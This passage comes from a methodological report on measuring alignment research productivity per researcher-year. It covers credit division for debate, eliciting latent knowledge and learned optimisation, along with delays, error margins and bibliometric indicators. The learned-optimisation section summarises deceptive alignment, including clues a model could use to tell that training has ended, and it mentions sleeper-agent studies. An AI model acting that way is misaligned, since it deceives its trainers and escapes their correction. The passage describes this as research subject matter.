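If the comparison has to span different years, the assessor can divide each group's papers per researcher by the average for all authors at the same conferences that year. If the average author wrote 1.0 papers in 2022 and 1.3 in 2025, a team of constant size that went from 10 papers to 13 would only have kept up with the average. Dividing by the total number of conference papers would be wrong, because a team of constant size would seem to decline whenever more people joined the field. The correction assumes that the team used AI about as much as everyone else did.

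### A scoring sheet

Each measure favours somebody, so an assessor should report several side by side. The sheet below compares researchers in agent foundations, a theoretical agenda, with those in interpretability, a mainly empirical one. The conference figures come from Silva and Oduro, and the company figure from Delaney and colleagues.

| Measure | Agent foundations | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
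| Conference papers, 2020–2025 | 37 | 761 |
| Share of all safety papers, 2020–2025 | 1.7% | 34.9% |
| Conference papers in 2020 | 6 | 19 |
| Conference papers in 2025 | 8 | about 417 |
| Company papers, January 2022 – July 2024 | no such category | 19 |
| Average field-normalised citations | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Forum posts, 2020–2025 | no count | no count |
| Papers containing a proof | no published count | no published count |
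| Usable techniques | no count | no count |

Silva and Oduro assigned each paper to one main topic, so no paper appears in both columns. The interpretability figures for 2020 and 2025 may include a few papers on monitoring AI systems. Both citation scores are 1.0 because each agenda is treated as its own field, and the average paper in any field scores 1 by definition. Field-normalised citations work for comparing two groups within an agenda, or both agendas within a wider field, but not for comparing two whole fields.

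The sheet has the least data on the measures where theory would be expected to do best. Silva and Oduro used a model to record whether each paper relied on a formal proof, and they plan to release the labels, so that row should be easy to fill. Filling the other rows requires reading the papers. One person could read all 37 agent foundations papers and a random 37 of the interpretability papers in a few weeks, note the problem statements, and search later papers and system cards for any use of the methods. The same person could record each author's employer, which would give fractional counts for MIRI, ARC and the three companies.

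## Dividing credit when one group's idea becomes another's technique

Several years after a theory group states a problem or proposes a method, another group may solve the problem or get the method to work. If only usable techniques count as output, the second group gets all the credit, and the theory group's researcher-years seem to have produced nothing. Dividing the credit between the groups corrects this, but only if the later work depended on the earlier work.

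A citation is weak evidence that a later technique came from an earlier paper's idea, because authors also cite papers to place their work in a field. Stronger evidence is that the later work used the earlier paper's content, such as a definition, a theorem or a test design, and not only its vocabulary. An assessor also has to judge whether the later work would have happened without the earlier paper.

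### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems through debates in which a human judge rewards the side that gave the most true and useful information. All three worked at OpenAI, so debate began in a company, although the paper is mostly theory.

Irving and his co-authors illustrate debate with the problem of counting the prime numbers below some huge number. One debater, Alice, states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. They keep halving the range until a single number is left, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime. Irving and his co-authors showed that, with perfect play, a judge limited to quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve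 with limited memory, however long it takes. In their one experiment, a classifier identified handwritten digits from only six pixels of each image. It was right 59.4% of the time, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose the pixels.

Later experiments showed that a dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts so hard that neither side can find the flaw, even if both know there is one. Beth Barnes described this "obfuscated arguments problem" in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules to deal with it. Alice still splits her claim into parts, but Bob now only gives the probability that each part is true. Alice then has to pick a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins. However, Alice can also lose with a correct argument if it depends on very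 small changes in the probabilities.

Two of the six authors worked at Google DeepMind, and Irving contributed while at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The other three, academics at Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin, found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) has since given a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. These papers build directly on the 2018 definitions and results.

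The experiments also use its content, with mixed results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) cites two studies that used the same set of reading questions, and debate helped judges in only one of them. It also describes how Radhakrishnan used reinforcement learning to train Anthropic's model Claude for short debates in 2023. If training a model for an experiment counts as use, debate is already a usable technique by this report's definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite three more recent experiments with encouraging results. Zac Kenton, who led one of the three, is among the Google DeepMind researchers Arb Research named.

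Complexity theorists had studied arguments between competing provers since 1981, though not as a way to train AI. Without the 2018 paper, Irving would probably have published the idea a little later. But much of the work that followed might not exist without Irving himself, who led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he moved to the institute, as he recounts in *Why I joined AISI*.

Credit for the 2018 paper belongs to OpenAI, whose researcher-years went into it. Christiano later founded ARC, but crediting ARC with a third of the paper would count output from time that isn't included in ARC's researcher-years.

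### Eliciting latent knowledge

ARC's best-known problem began in a theory group. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined a model that predicts what cameras will show if people follow a certain plan. A plan that tampers with the cameras could produce a reassuring picture while something terrible happens. The model may represent what is actually happening, so the problem is to train it to report this. A model trained to answer questions might become a "direct translator", which reports what it represents, or a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from the footage. The two give the same answers wherever people can judge correctly, so rewarding correct answers in those cases does not favor the direct translator.

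ARC called the problem closely related to an older one, ontology identification. It described its main contribution as a list of possible approaches and a more precise account of why the problem is hard.

A year later, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for finding what a model represents as true without using its answers. The method turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, with one statement that answers yes and another that answers no. It then searches the model's internal activity for a pattern that assigns the two statements probabilities adding up to about one, without assigning one half to both. The method was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. When misleading prompts lowered one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, the method's accuracy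 did not fall.

All four authors were at UC Berkeley or Peking University. They cite ARC and thank Christiano for discussing the work's longer-term impact, but they contrast ARC's worst-case theoretical problem with their own empirical one. Their method does not rely on ARC's proposals, and they had other reasons to develop it, such as the tendency of models to repeat common misconceptions. The method would probably have appeared without ARC's report, perhaps with a different explanation of why it mattered.

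ARC has a stronger claim to a share of the credit for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), in which Mallen, Brumley and colleagues say they extend ARC's approach. They trained 96 models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the question and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared. They then trained probes, simple programs that read a model's internal activity, on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. This setup copies the structure of ARC's problem, in which people can check only some of the answers and the model may be untruthful about the rest. The best probe recovered 75% of the performance gap between a probe trained on Bob's errors and one trained on correct answers.

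Mallen and Brumley's team worked at the research group EleutherAI and the University of Washington, so neither of these experiments shows a company turning ARC's theory into a technique. EleutherAI's project page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* credits Christiano and ARC with identifying the problem.

Citations do not always preserve that credit. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes eliciting latent knowledge as a field and cites Burns and colleagues, not ARC, for the field's aim. By contrast, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains the direct translator and the human simulator and builds on the problem they pose. It trains a model under varying standards of oversight, hoping the model will later answer as if an ideal evaluator were checking. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes ARC's problem and proves impossibility results about it. An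 assessor who counted only citations would miss how much more the last two papers owe to ARC than the first does.

### Learned optimisation

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues asked what happens if training produces a model that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. Suppose a model is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for red things instead, and nobody would notice until they tried it with blue doors.

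The most worrying case in the paper is deceptive alignment, in which the model understands the training objective but pursues it only to avoid being changed, then pursues its own objective once it is safe from modification. The paper lists clues such a model could use to tell that training is over, such as the solution to a calculation too hard for anyone to have done during training.

MIRI supported the research, and one of the five authors, Scott Garrabrant, worked there. If MIRI paid for everyone's time, a ratio based on money should credit MIRI with the whole paper. A ratio based on its own staff's researcher-years should credit it with a fifth.

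Evan Hubinger is part of the link to Anthropic. Arb Research listed him among the company's safety researchers in 2025, and he was the lead author of a 2024 study of "sleeper agents", language models deliberately trained to misbehave. Mallen and colleagues describe sleeper agents as models of deceptive alignment and cite the 2019 paper for that concept.

This supports a limited connection. In the 2019 paper, a model becomes deceptive because training has given it an objective of its own. In a sleeper agent, researchers put the bad behaviour there on purpose, and the model need not be pursuing any objective. Such an experiment uses the 2019 paper's description of the danger without testing its argument about the cause. It can show whether people could detect or remove deception, but not whether ordinary training would produce it.

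Other researchers were already planting hidden behaviours in AI models, so someone would probably have planted them in language models anyway. They might not have treated the result as a model of an AI system deceiving its trainers, and MIRI's most plausible claim is to a share of the credit for that interpretation.

### Three ways to divide the credit

For example, three groups contributed to the best probe that Mallen and colleagues tested. ARC stated the problem, Burns and colleagues introduced the contrast pairs that the probe uses, and Mallen and colleagues built the test models and showed that the probe worked on them. If the probe counts as one result, the three groups' shares of the credit must add up to one, as they would for a paper's co-authors.

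The simplest rule gives all the credit to the group that made the technique work. Under this rule, Mallen and colleagues get 1 and ARC gets 0. This avoids arguments about influence, but a group can never get credit for stating a problem.

Splitting the credit equally gives each group a third. This avoids judging which steps mattered more, but someone still has to decide where the chain starts. If we add the earlier work on ontology identification as a fourth step, ARC's share falls to a quarter. A chain for debate could go back to complexity theory from 1981, which would shrink OpenAI's share in the same way.

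The last rule asks how much of the result would have been lost without each step:

share of a step = loss without that step ÷ sum of the losses for all steps

The division is needed because the losses rarely add up to one. For example, if three steps are all essential, removing any one of them loses everything, so the losses add up to three.

We can estimate the loss from leaving out the contrast pairs using the experiment's results. The best probe that did not use them recovered 69% of the gap instead of 75%, a loss of 6 points out of 75, or 8%. The other losses are guesses. Without Mallen and colleagues, perhaps 70% of the result would have been lost, since someone else might have built similar test models. Without ARC, the loss might be only 10% if researchers worried about untruthful models would have designed such a test anyway, or 60% if the design came from ARC's report.

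| Rule | ARC | Burns and colleagues | Mallen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the group that made it work | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal shares | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| By loss, if 10% would be lost without ARC | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| By loss, if 60% would be lost without ARC | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.51 |

Suppose ARC spent one researcher-year on its report and Mallen and colleagues spent two on their experiments. Under the first rule, ARC has 0 results per researcher-year and Mallen and colleagues have 0.5. With equal shares, ARC has 0.33 and they have 0.17. Dividing by loss gives ARC 0.11 and them 0.40 on the low guess, and gives ARC 0.43 and them 0.25 on the high one.

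Credit by loss is the best of these rules in principle, because it gives little to a group whose work others would soon have done. But its result depends on guesses about what would have happened without the group, and a theory group will tend to overestimate its own importance. The 8% for contrast pairs is also too low if the paper by Burns and colleagues helped inspire the later study as well as supplying part of its method. If two groups have the same idea at the same time, removing either one loses nothing, so neither gets any credit. An assessor could ask each group and a few outsiders for separate estimates, then report the range next to the result of the first rule.

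Equal shares have a different problem when many results follow from one idea. If ten techniques came out of ARC's report in the same way, ARC would get credit for 3.3 results from one researcher-year of work. A good problem statement may well deserve that much credit, but a group would get just as much for a popular problem that turned out to be misguided.

ARC's problem statement itself also counts as output under the earlier rule for problem statements, because outside researchers have published attempts to solve it. Adding a share of the resulting techniques to the same total would credit ARC twice for one piece of work, so the scoring sheet should keep the problem statement and that share in separate rows.

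### What theorists take from companies

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Hubinger and colleagues, took the concept of the "reward-result gap" from *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), whose lead author, Jan Leike, was then at DeepMind. The gap is the difference between the reward used in training and the reward that would best explain what the trained system does. The 2019 paper treats a model with the wrong objective as a special case of this gap. With equal shares, DeepMind would get half the credit for that idea. It would get much less if credit depended on how much the 2019 argument would lose without the 2018 contribution, since the argument works without the older term.

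Debate theorists owe more to experiments. Researchers found the obfuscated arguments problem while testing debate, and the theory papers from 2024 onwards are largely attempts to get around it. Without those tests, theorists might have kept proving results about a form of debate that fails in practice. Irving and his co-authors also relied on AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, as evidence that systems can become very strong by playing against themselves.

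Researchers studying latent knowledge needed models to test. Burns and colleagues used six, including Google's T5, Facebook's RoBERTa, Microsoft's DeBERTa and two models built on T5. Without those five, they would have had only GPT-J. Their method's lead over the model's own answers was larger on GPT-J than across all six models (5.7 percentage points compared with 4), but a result from one model would have been much weaker evidence. They would also have lost their test with misleading prompts, which relied on one of the models built on T5. Mallen and colleagues depended less on companies, since they would still have had 72 of their 96 models without Meta's Llama-2 and a model from Mistral.

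Google's T5 team should not share the credit for these experiments, because its members were not doing alignment research and their time is not counted in any alignment team's researcher-years. A free model is better listed as an unpaid input, like donated computing power. Alignment researchers at companies should get a share when they contribute an idea or a finding, under the same rule that gives ARC a share of the credit for a technique.

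## Calculating the ratio and its margin of error

At least one person has calculated a ratio for MIRI and compared it with an outside standard. The figure appears in an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum under *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy* (2018), a post by a philosopher of science who goes by Dunja. The exchange probably dates from spring 2018, because one commenter calls an interview with the head of Open Philanthropy recent, and Wiblin and Harris (2018) published that interview, *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*, on 27 February.

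Dunja asked what justified Open Philanthropy's $3.75 million grant to MIRI. She defined efficiency, her term for normalised output, as epistemic success divided by the time and cost of the research. In MIRI's publication list, she counted no journal articles since 2015, five conference papers in 2016 (some of them apparently technical reports) and no conference papers in 2017.

A commenter called Gregory, who disclosed that he benefited from Open Philanthropy's money and donated to MIRI, replied that conferences matter more than journals in computer science. He also recalled his old draft on MIRI's publications. He had made a very broad comparison with groups such as Norwegian computer scientists, for whom he got "~0.5 to 1 paper per person year", and MIRI's peer-reviewed technical work seemed about on par. He described the draft as rough and two years out of date, and didn't say which papers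 or how many people he had counted.

MIRI's publication list allows a rough check. The table shows the list's conference and workshop papers by year of the event.

| Year | Main conference papers | Workshop papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4 | 2 |
| 2016 | 3 | 4 |
| 2017 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 7 |

Dunja's five papers for 2016 are probably two from the main programme of a conference on uncertainty in AI and three from a workshop. She missed the 2017 paper, which Gregory pointed out. The paper presents part of MIRI's work on logical induction, the result that persuaded Open Philanthropy's reviewer.

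The number of researchers is harder to find. In 2016 Open Philanthropy wrote that $3–4 million a year would pay for nine core researchers and four to eight supporting ones, and MIRI was then spending about $2 million. Five to ten researchers is therefore a reasonable guess, or 15 to 30 researcher-years over the three years. The eight main conference papers come to 0.27 to 0.53 per researcher-year. Adding the workshop papers brings the total to 15, or 0.5 to 1.0 per researcher-year, which is the same as Gregory's range for the Norwegians. His "about on par" therefore holds if workshop papers count, but it is doubtful if they are left out because workshops usually review papers less strictly.

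The ratio also depends on which years are counted. Gregory's draft must have stopped around the start of 2016, while Dunja was complaining about 2016 and 2017. MIRI produced 0.4 to 0.8 main conference papers per researcher-year in 2015 and 0.2 to 0.4 in 2016 and 2017, so Gregory could have been right about the earlier period and Dunja about the later one.

Some of the credit belongs to people outside MIRI. According to MIRI, one author of the two uncertainty papers worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and another at Google DeepMind. Counting only MIRI's share of those two papers reduces the total from eight to about seven. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) lists Abram Demski among that year's new research staff, but he had co-authored papers on MIRI's list since 2013, so any count of MIRI's employees probably leaves out his time before 2017.

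### The period and the delay

The assessor should start by choosing a period, before looking at the results. One year is usually too short. MIRI's main conference papers fell from four in 2015 to one in 2017, so the group could look four times as productive if assessed on 2015 alone as on 2017 alone. *2017 AI risk literature review*, an evaluation of safety organisations for donors, relied on papers from a single year, with the stated hope that output did not vary too much from year to year.

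Research also takes time to become a countable publication. Dunja was right that MIRI had no recent journal articles, but three works that MIRI released in 2016 and 2017 were later published or accepted by journals, one in 2019 and two in 2020, with one of them still forthcoming. A fourth work from 2017 appeared at a conference in 2018. Crediting each paper to the year it first appeared adds these four to the count for 2016 and 2017, and moves one of the existing four back to 2015. This brings the total to seven, which Dunja could not have known in 2018. That is 0.35 to 0.7 per researcher-year, much closer to the Norwegian figure.

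Critics had made a similar complaint four years earlier. *Tumblr on MIRI* (2014), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, quotes a critic with a physics doctorate who found MIRI's papers on Löb's theorem interesting but noted that none of the results had been peer reviewed. Löb's theorem concerns what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, and one of the works that reached a journal in 2019 generalises it.

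The usual correction is to compare the researcher-years of one period with the results of a later one:

output per researcher-year = results from year s + d to year e + d ÷ researcher-years from year s to year e

Here s and e are the first and last years of work, and d is the delay. If d is two years, work from 2018 to 2021 is matched with results from 2020 to 2023.

Leaving out the delay penalises teams that are growing, because this year's results came from a smaller team. If a team grows at a yearly rate g and its output per person stays the same, dividing each year's results by that year's headcount understates its productivity by a factor of

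(1 + g)ᵈ

Anthropic's team grew by about 39% a year, according to the counts in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* and its 2022 predecessor. At that rate, a two-year delay between research and output would make Anthropic's output per researcher look about half as high as it was. The delay would not affect the figure for a group of constant size, as MIRI appears to have been in those counts.

The delay between work and results may be longer for theory than for experiments, and it will usually be longer for a usable technique than for a paper. An assessor can estimate the delay from past results, but the estimate will be too short if it includes only work that has already succeeded, because the slowest results have not appeared yet. It is better to repeat the calculation with delays of, say, one, three and five years and see whether the ranking changes. Each calculation has to exclude the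 most recent years of work for every group.

### Low and high values

Each input and output then needs a low and a high value. The widest possible range for the ratio comes from pairing opposite extremes:

lowest ratio = lowest output ÷ highest input

highest ratio = highest output ÷ lowest input

Anthropic's two headcounts, the narrow 40 and the broad 119 in Mint, show how wide this range can be. If Anthropic produced 60 safety papers in a year (an invented figure), it would have 1.5 papers per researcher on the narrow count and about 0.5 on the broad one, a threefold difference due only to the headcount. If Anthropic is right that 119 is too low, the 0.5 would fall further.

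The range narrows once the papers and the researchers meet the same definition of safety work. Suppose that 40 papers meet the narrow definition and 80 meet the broad one:

| | 40 papers, narrow definition | 80 papers, broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| 40 researchers, narrow definition | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 119 researchers, broad definition | 0.34 | 0.67 |

The ratio ranges from 0.34 to 2.0 when the definitions are mixed, but is either 1.0 or 0.67 when they match. An assessor should report those last two ratios separately, each with its own margin of error, because they measure different things.

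Within one definition, the remaining errors are mostly ordinary ignorance, such as a team page that is out of date. If the errors in output and input are independent, they partly cancel. Suppose that the paper count could be wrong by a factor of a in either direction, and the headcount by a factor of b. A standard approximation for the ratio's own factor is

combined factor = exp(√((ln a)² + (ln b)²))

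If a is 1.3 and b is 1.5, the combined factor is about 1.6. A ratio of 1.0 then has a range of about 0.6 to 1.6, compared with 0.5 to 2.0 from pairing the extremes. If two groups each have this much uncertainty, combining their factors in the same way gives about 2, so one group would have to look about twice as productive as the other before the difference exceeded the margin of error. A smaller difference is enough if the same person counted both groups by the same method, since some of the mistakes will then affect both equally and cancel.

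Spending can be measured much more precisely than the number of researchers. MIRI spent between $5.55 million and $5.75 million from 2015 to 2017, a range of less than 4%, while the guess of five to ten researchers spans a factor of two. But this precision applies only to money already spent. MIRI (2017) estimated that year's spending at $1.9 million, while MIRI (2018) put it at $2.1 million. The 2018 post also forecast ordinary spending of $4.4–5.5 million for 2019, with most of the uncertainty coming from the number of new staff. MIRI spent $6.05 million that year. The forecast excluded the cost of moving offices, so it was not necessarily wrong, but an assessor who used it as the input range would have missed the true total.

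### Per researcher and per dollar

Even with exact figures, the ranking can depend on the input. In this invented example, a theory group and a company team produce results of equal value:

| | Theory group | Company team |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 5 | 50 |
| Spending in a year | $1.5 million | $100 million |
| Results in a year | 5 | 100 |
| Results per researcher | 1 | 2 |
| Cost per result | $300,000 | $1 million |

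The company team produces twice as much per researcher as the theory group, but each of its results costs more than three times as much. This is because the company team spends $2 million per researcher, including computing power, while the theory group spends $300,000. The company team would lead on both measures only if it spent less than $600,000 per researcher.

Which measure to use depends on what is scarce. If many good researchers are looking for funding, the theory group is the better use of money, provided it can grow without becoming less productive. If money is plentiful and suitable researchers are rare, each researcher produces more at the company.

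Something like this reversal occurs in the MIRI exchange. Dunja remarked that €1.5 million, the size of a large European starting grant, usually funds a team of five for five years. At the Norwegian rate of 0.5 to 1 paper per person-year, such a team would write 12.5 to 25 papers, at €60,000 to €120,000 each. MIRI's papers cost about $700,000 each, or about $370,000 if workshop papers count. MIRI could therefore produce as many papers per researcher as the Norwegians and still spend 3 to 12 times as much on each paper, ignoring the exchange rate. Part of that gap is probably artificial, since MIRI's spending covers the whole organisation and a university often pays for things that a grant does not.

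For company teams, output per dollar is rarely an independent check on output per researcher-year, because the spending estimate is calculated from the headcount. If the headcount is three times too high, both ratios will make the team look a third as productive as it is.

### Small numbers

Even with accurate data, a group's results depend partly on luck, which matters most when there are few of them. Suppose a large agenda has produced 10 usable techniques in 1,000 researcher-years, and a small one has produced none in 40. At the large agenda's rate, 40 researcher-years would produce an average of 0.4 techniques, so the lack of results is only weak evidence that the small agenda doesn't work.

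The simplest way to test this is to assume that successes follow a Poisson distribution. This means that they arrive independently of each other, at a constant average rate per researcher-year. If the rate is r and a group works for N researcher-years, the probability of exactly k successes is

P(k) = (rN)ᵏ × e⁻ʳᴺ ÷ k!

The large agenda's observed rate is 0.01 successes per researcher-year. If the small agenda were equally productive, it would average 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 successes over its 40 researcher-years, and the probability of it having no successes would be e⁻⁰·⁴, or about 67%.

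The 95% intervals make the same point. They contain the underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with each record:

| | Large agenda | Small agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years | 1,000 | 40 |
| Usable techniques | 10 | 0 |
| Observed rate per researcher-year | 0.01 | 0 |
| 95% interval for the underlying rate | 0.005 to 0.018 | 0 to 0.09 |

The small agenda's interval contains the large agenda's entire interval. Its true rate could be zero or several times the large agenda's. The record is still evidence against the claim that the small agenda is ten times as productive. But one success would have given the small agenda an observed rate of 0.025, two and a half times the large agenda's.

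An absence of results is strong evidence of a lower rate only if it would be unlikely at the large agenda's rate. The probability of no successes falls to 5% when the expected number, rN, is about 3. At a rate of 0.01, that takes 300 researcher-years, or 30 years for a group of ten. This calculation treats the large agenda's rate as known. Allowing for luck in its ten successes raises the requirement to about 350 researcher-years.

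Another way to weigh the evidence is to compare two hypotheses. If the small agenda were only a tenth as productive as the large one, it would have no successes in 40 researcher-years about 96% of the time, compared with 67% if the two were equally productive. The record is therefore about 1.4 times as likely under the first hypothesis. Someone who initially considered the two hypotheses equally likely should now give the first a probability of about 59%. After 300 researcher-years without a success, that probability would be about 94%.

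The theory groups have done far fewer than 300 researcher-years of work. ARC had done 12.5 to 20 by the end of 2025 on the narrow headcount, and ten researchers at MIRI from 2013 to 2023 would make 110. If the rate of 0.01 were right, MIRI would still have had a one in three chance of producing no usable technique. Nobody has measured the real rate, and if it is higher, a lack of results would count more against these groups. At 0.03 per researcher-year, 100 researcher-years would be enough instead of 300.

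The MIRI paper count also depends partly on chance. A count of eight is compatible with an expected number from about 3.5 to 16. Dividing that range by 15 to 30 researcher-years gives 0.1 to 1.1 papers per researcher-year, which includes the whole Norwegian range and much lower values. The apparent decline after 2015 could also easily be chance. If MIRI's size and productivity were constant for the three years, at least half of the eight papers would still fall in the first year about one time in four.

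In the invented comparison of the theory group and the company team, most of the uncertainty comes from the theory group having only five results. If the two were equally productive per researcher, the theory group would have five or fewer of the combined 105 results about 8% of the time. If they were equally productive per dollar, it would have five or more about 2% of the time. The evidence that the theory group produces more per dollar is therefore stronger than the evidence that the company team produces more per researcher.

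### When the assumptions fail

The Poisson assumption understates the uncertainty because real successes are not independent. One good idea can lead to several techniques within a year or two. If the large agenda's ten techniques came from only four separate ideas, treating the record as four successes would be more accurate and would widen the interval for its rate from 0.005–0.018 to about 0.003–0.026 techniques per researcher-year. The rate may also change over time. A theoretical agenda might spend decades of researcher time on definitions before producing anything usable, so its output in the first 40 researcher-years would be a poor guide to its output in the next 40.

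Differences in value between techniques widen the intervals much more. A count treats them all as equal, but a few may be worth more than all the rest together. Mint reports that a core team of about a dozen people, out of a workforce of about 4,000, did most of DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on protein folding. Wiblin and Harris describe Open Philanthropy as looking for successes on the scale of the Green Revolution, which would justify many grants that achieve nothing. Open Philanthropy's larger grant to MIRI in 2017 similarly rested mainly on one reviewer's opinion of a single result, logical induction.

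A simple formula shows how much information is left when the values are unequal. If v is the value of each result, then

effective number of results = (sum of v)² ÷ sum of v²

Ten results worth 1 each have an effective number of 10² ÷ 10 = 10. If nine are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 91, for a total of 100, the effective number is 100² ÷ (9 + 91²), or about 1.2, so the record of 1,000 researcher-years is about as informative as a single success. The top of the 95% interval is about four times the bottom with ten equal results, and about 200 times the bottom with one.

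The comparison with the small agenda provides almost no evidence about which agenda is more productive. If results worth 91 arrive once per 1,000 researcher-years, an equally productive agenda would have no such results in 40 researcher-years about 96% of the time. An agenda would have to go about 3,000 researcher-years without such a result before there was strong evidence that its rate was lower, and that is nearly as many researcher-years as the whole field of technical AI safety has worked since 2010.

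These values are also hard to agree on. *2018 AI safety literature review* describes MIRI's work as technical, abstract and hard to judge independently without believing a good deal in its long-term vision. Two reviewers could value the same paper at 1 and 91. An assessor should therefore calculate the ratio with and without the most valuable result, and treat the ranking as unsettled if removing that result changes it.

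### Signs that a published ratio is unreliable

- The source gives a single number without a range, or a range that covers only one kind of error.
- The paper count covers a whole company while the headcount covers one team.
- Someone estimated the headcount partly from the number of publications.
- The list of papers and people is unavailable, as with Gregory's draft.
- The period is a single year, runs up to the present with no allowance for delay, or begins just before a group's best-known result.
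- One group was growing quickly, and the calculation applies its latest headcount to earlier years.
- Either group has fewer than about ten results. With four, the top of the 95% interval is already more than nine times the bottom.
- The source treats zero results as a failure without calculating how many an average group of that size would have had.
- The ranking reverses when dollars replace researchers, or when one result drops out, and the source mentions only the version that suits its argument.
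- The comparison group works in a field where papers are much easier or harder to publish.

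## Whether output per researcher-year is a fair measure

The main argument for using output per researcher-year is that large teams would otherwise win on size alone. Funders also already compare groups on value for money. A donor who gives $1 million to one group has in effect decided that the money would do less good at another. If the donor writes that comparison down as a ratio, other people can check the headcount and the list of papers, which they can't do if the donor relies on an impression.

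### The dispute over productivity indicators

Specialists in research measurement have had this argument about universities. *A farewell to the MNCS and like size-independent indicators* (Abramo and D'Angelo, 2016) criticises the mean normalised citation score (MNCS), the average field-normalised citation score of a group's papers, because it doesn't account for how many people wrote the papers or what the work cost.

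Abramo and D'Angelo imagine two universities with the same staff, money and fields. One publishes 100 articles with 10 citations each. The other publishes 100 articles with 10 citations each and another 100 with 5 each. The second university averages 7.5 citations per article, 25% less than the first, although it got 50% more citations from the same resources. A university can therefore lower its average by publishing an extra article that is cited slightly less than its others. They argue that no measure of performance should fall when output rises and inputs stay the same.

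Fractional scientific strength (FSS) is roughly the field-normalised citations that a group receives per researcher, whereas the mean normalised citation score (MNCS) is an average per paper. In a ranking of more than 36,000 Italian science professors by both indicators, 42.7% of those in the top quarter by FSS were not in the top quarter by MNCS. One chemist with a single, highly cited paper ranked first of 419 in her field by MNCS and 402nd by FSS. A theory group that published one admired paper in five years would benefit from a per-paper average in the same way.

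However, this does not justify counting papers per researcher-year. In *How do you define and measure research productivity?* (2014), Abramo and D'Angelo wrote that publications per researcher make little sense as an economic measure of productivity. They want output weighted by impact, and preferably an allowance for capital as well as labour.

Waltman, van Eck and colleagues (2016), in *The elephant in the room*, agreed that ignoring productivity is a serious shortcoming but doubted that anyone could measure it well. Their ranking covers 750 universities in 48 countries. To include productivity in it, they would need the number of researchers in each field at each university, the share of their time spent on research instead of teaching, and definitions that every country applies the same way. They would also need these data for the rest of the world as a baseline.

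Alignment is a much smaller field, and someone could send a questionnaire to all 67 organisations on McAleese's list. But the companies declined to give Olson their headcounts, and the research time of an engineer who splits her week between a product and a safety experiment is as hard to count as that of a professor who teaches. The data are therefore less reliable for company teams than for nonprofits.

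Waltman and colleagues also point out that FSS covers only articles in journals that the databases include. A group that spends half its time on software or data sets looks half as productive, because all of its researchers' time counts as input but only half of their work counts as output. MNCS avoids this penalty by leaving the other work out of both input and output. Counting alignment papers per researcher-year would penalise MIRI for time spent on forum posts and OpenAI for time spent on system cards, unless the assessor counted those too.

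Efficiency is only one kind of performance. A physicist looking for a job may want the university that contributes most in total, while a policy maker may want the one that contributes most for its budget. Likewise, someone who wonders whether the field will solve alignment in time needs to know its total output, while a donor needs to know output per researcher-year or per dollar.

A decade later, specialists still have no standard measure. *Nonlinear Journal Prestige Normalized Productivity* (2026) cites a review of 108 indicators for individual researchers and a comparison of 44 that found no universally accepted indicator.

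Two widely known statements on research assessment warn against relying on counts alone. One is the *San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment* (DORA), which a group of journal editors and publishers began at a meeting in December 2012. Its main target is the journal impact factor, a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal's articles. It asks funders to state their criteria, to give a paper's content much more weight than publication metrics, and to consider data sets, software and influence on policy as well as papers. It also asks suppliers of metrics to allow for differences between subjects.

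Hicks, Wouters and colleagues (2015), in the *Leiden Manifesto for Research Metrics*, complained that research evaluation increasingly relies on data instead of expert judgement. The first of their ten principles is that numbers should support that judgement. They wanted researchers to be able to hold evaluators to account, and evaluators to be able to scrutinise their indicators. Waltman and Wouters helped write both the manifesto and the reply to Abramo and D'Angelo. Neither rules out a productivity ratio, but a funder who ranked MIRI against Anthropic on papers per researcher-year without reading any of the papers would be ignoring both.

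### Whether output rises in proportion to size

Dividing output by researcher-years assumes that a group of 40 should produce as much as ten groups of four. If larger groups produce less per person simply because they are large, the ratio will make small theory groups look more productive, whatever the merits of theory.

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, tested this for individual researchers. They took 374 Canadian university scientists who won operating grants from the country's main funder of basic science in 2002, and compared four years of grant money with the papers each scientist published from 2003 to 2006. They fitted the formula

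impact = a × Fᵇ

where F is funding and a and b are constants. If b is 1, doubling the grant doubles the impact. If b is below 1, impact per dollar falls as grants grow. They estimated b for four measures of impact:

| Measure of impact | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Citations to those papers | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Citations to the best paper | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
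| Number of very highly cited papers | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

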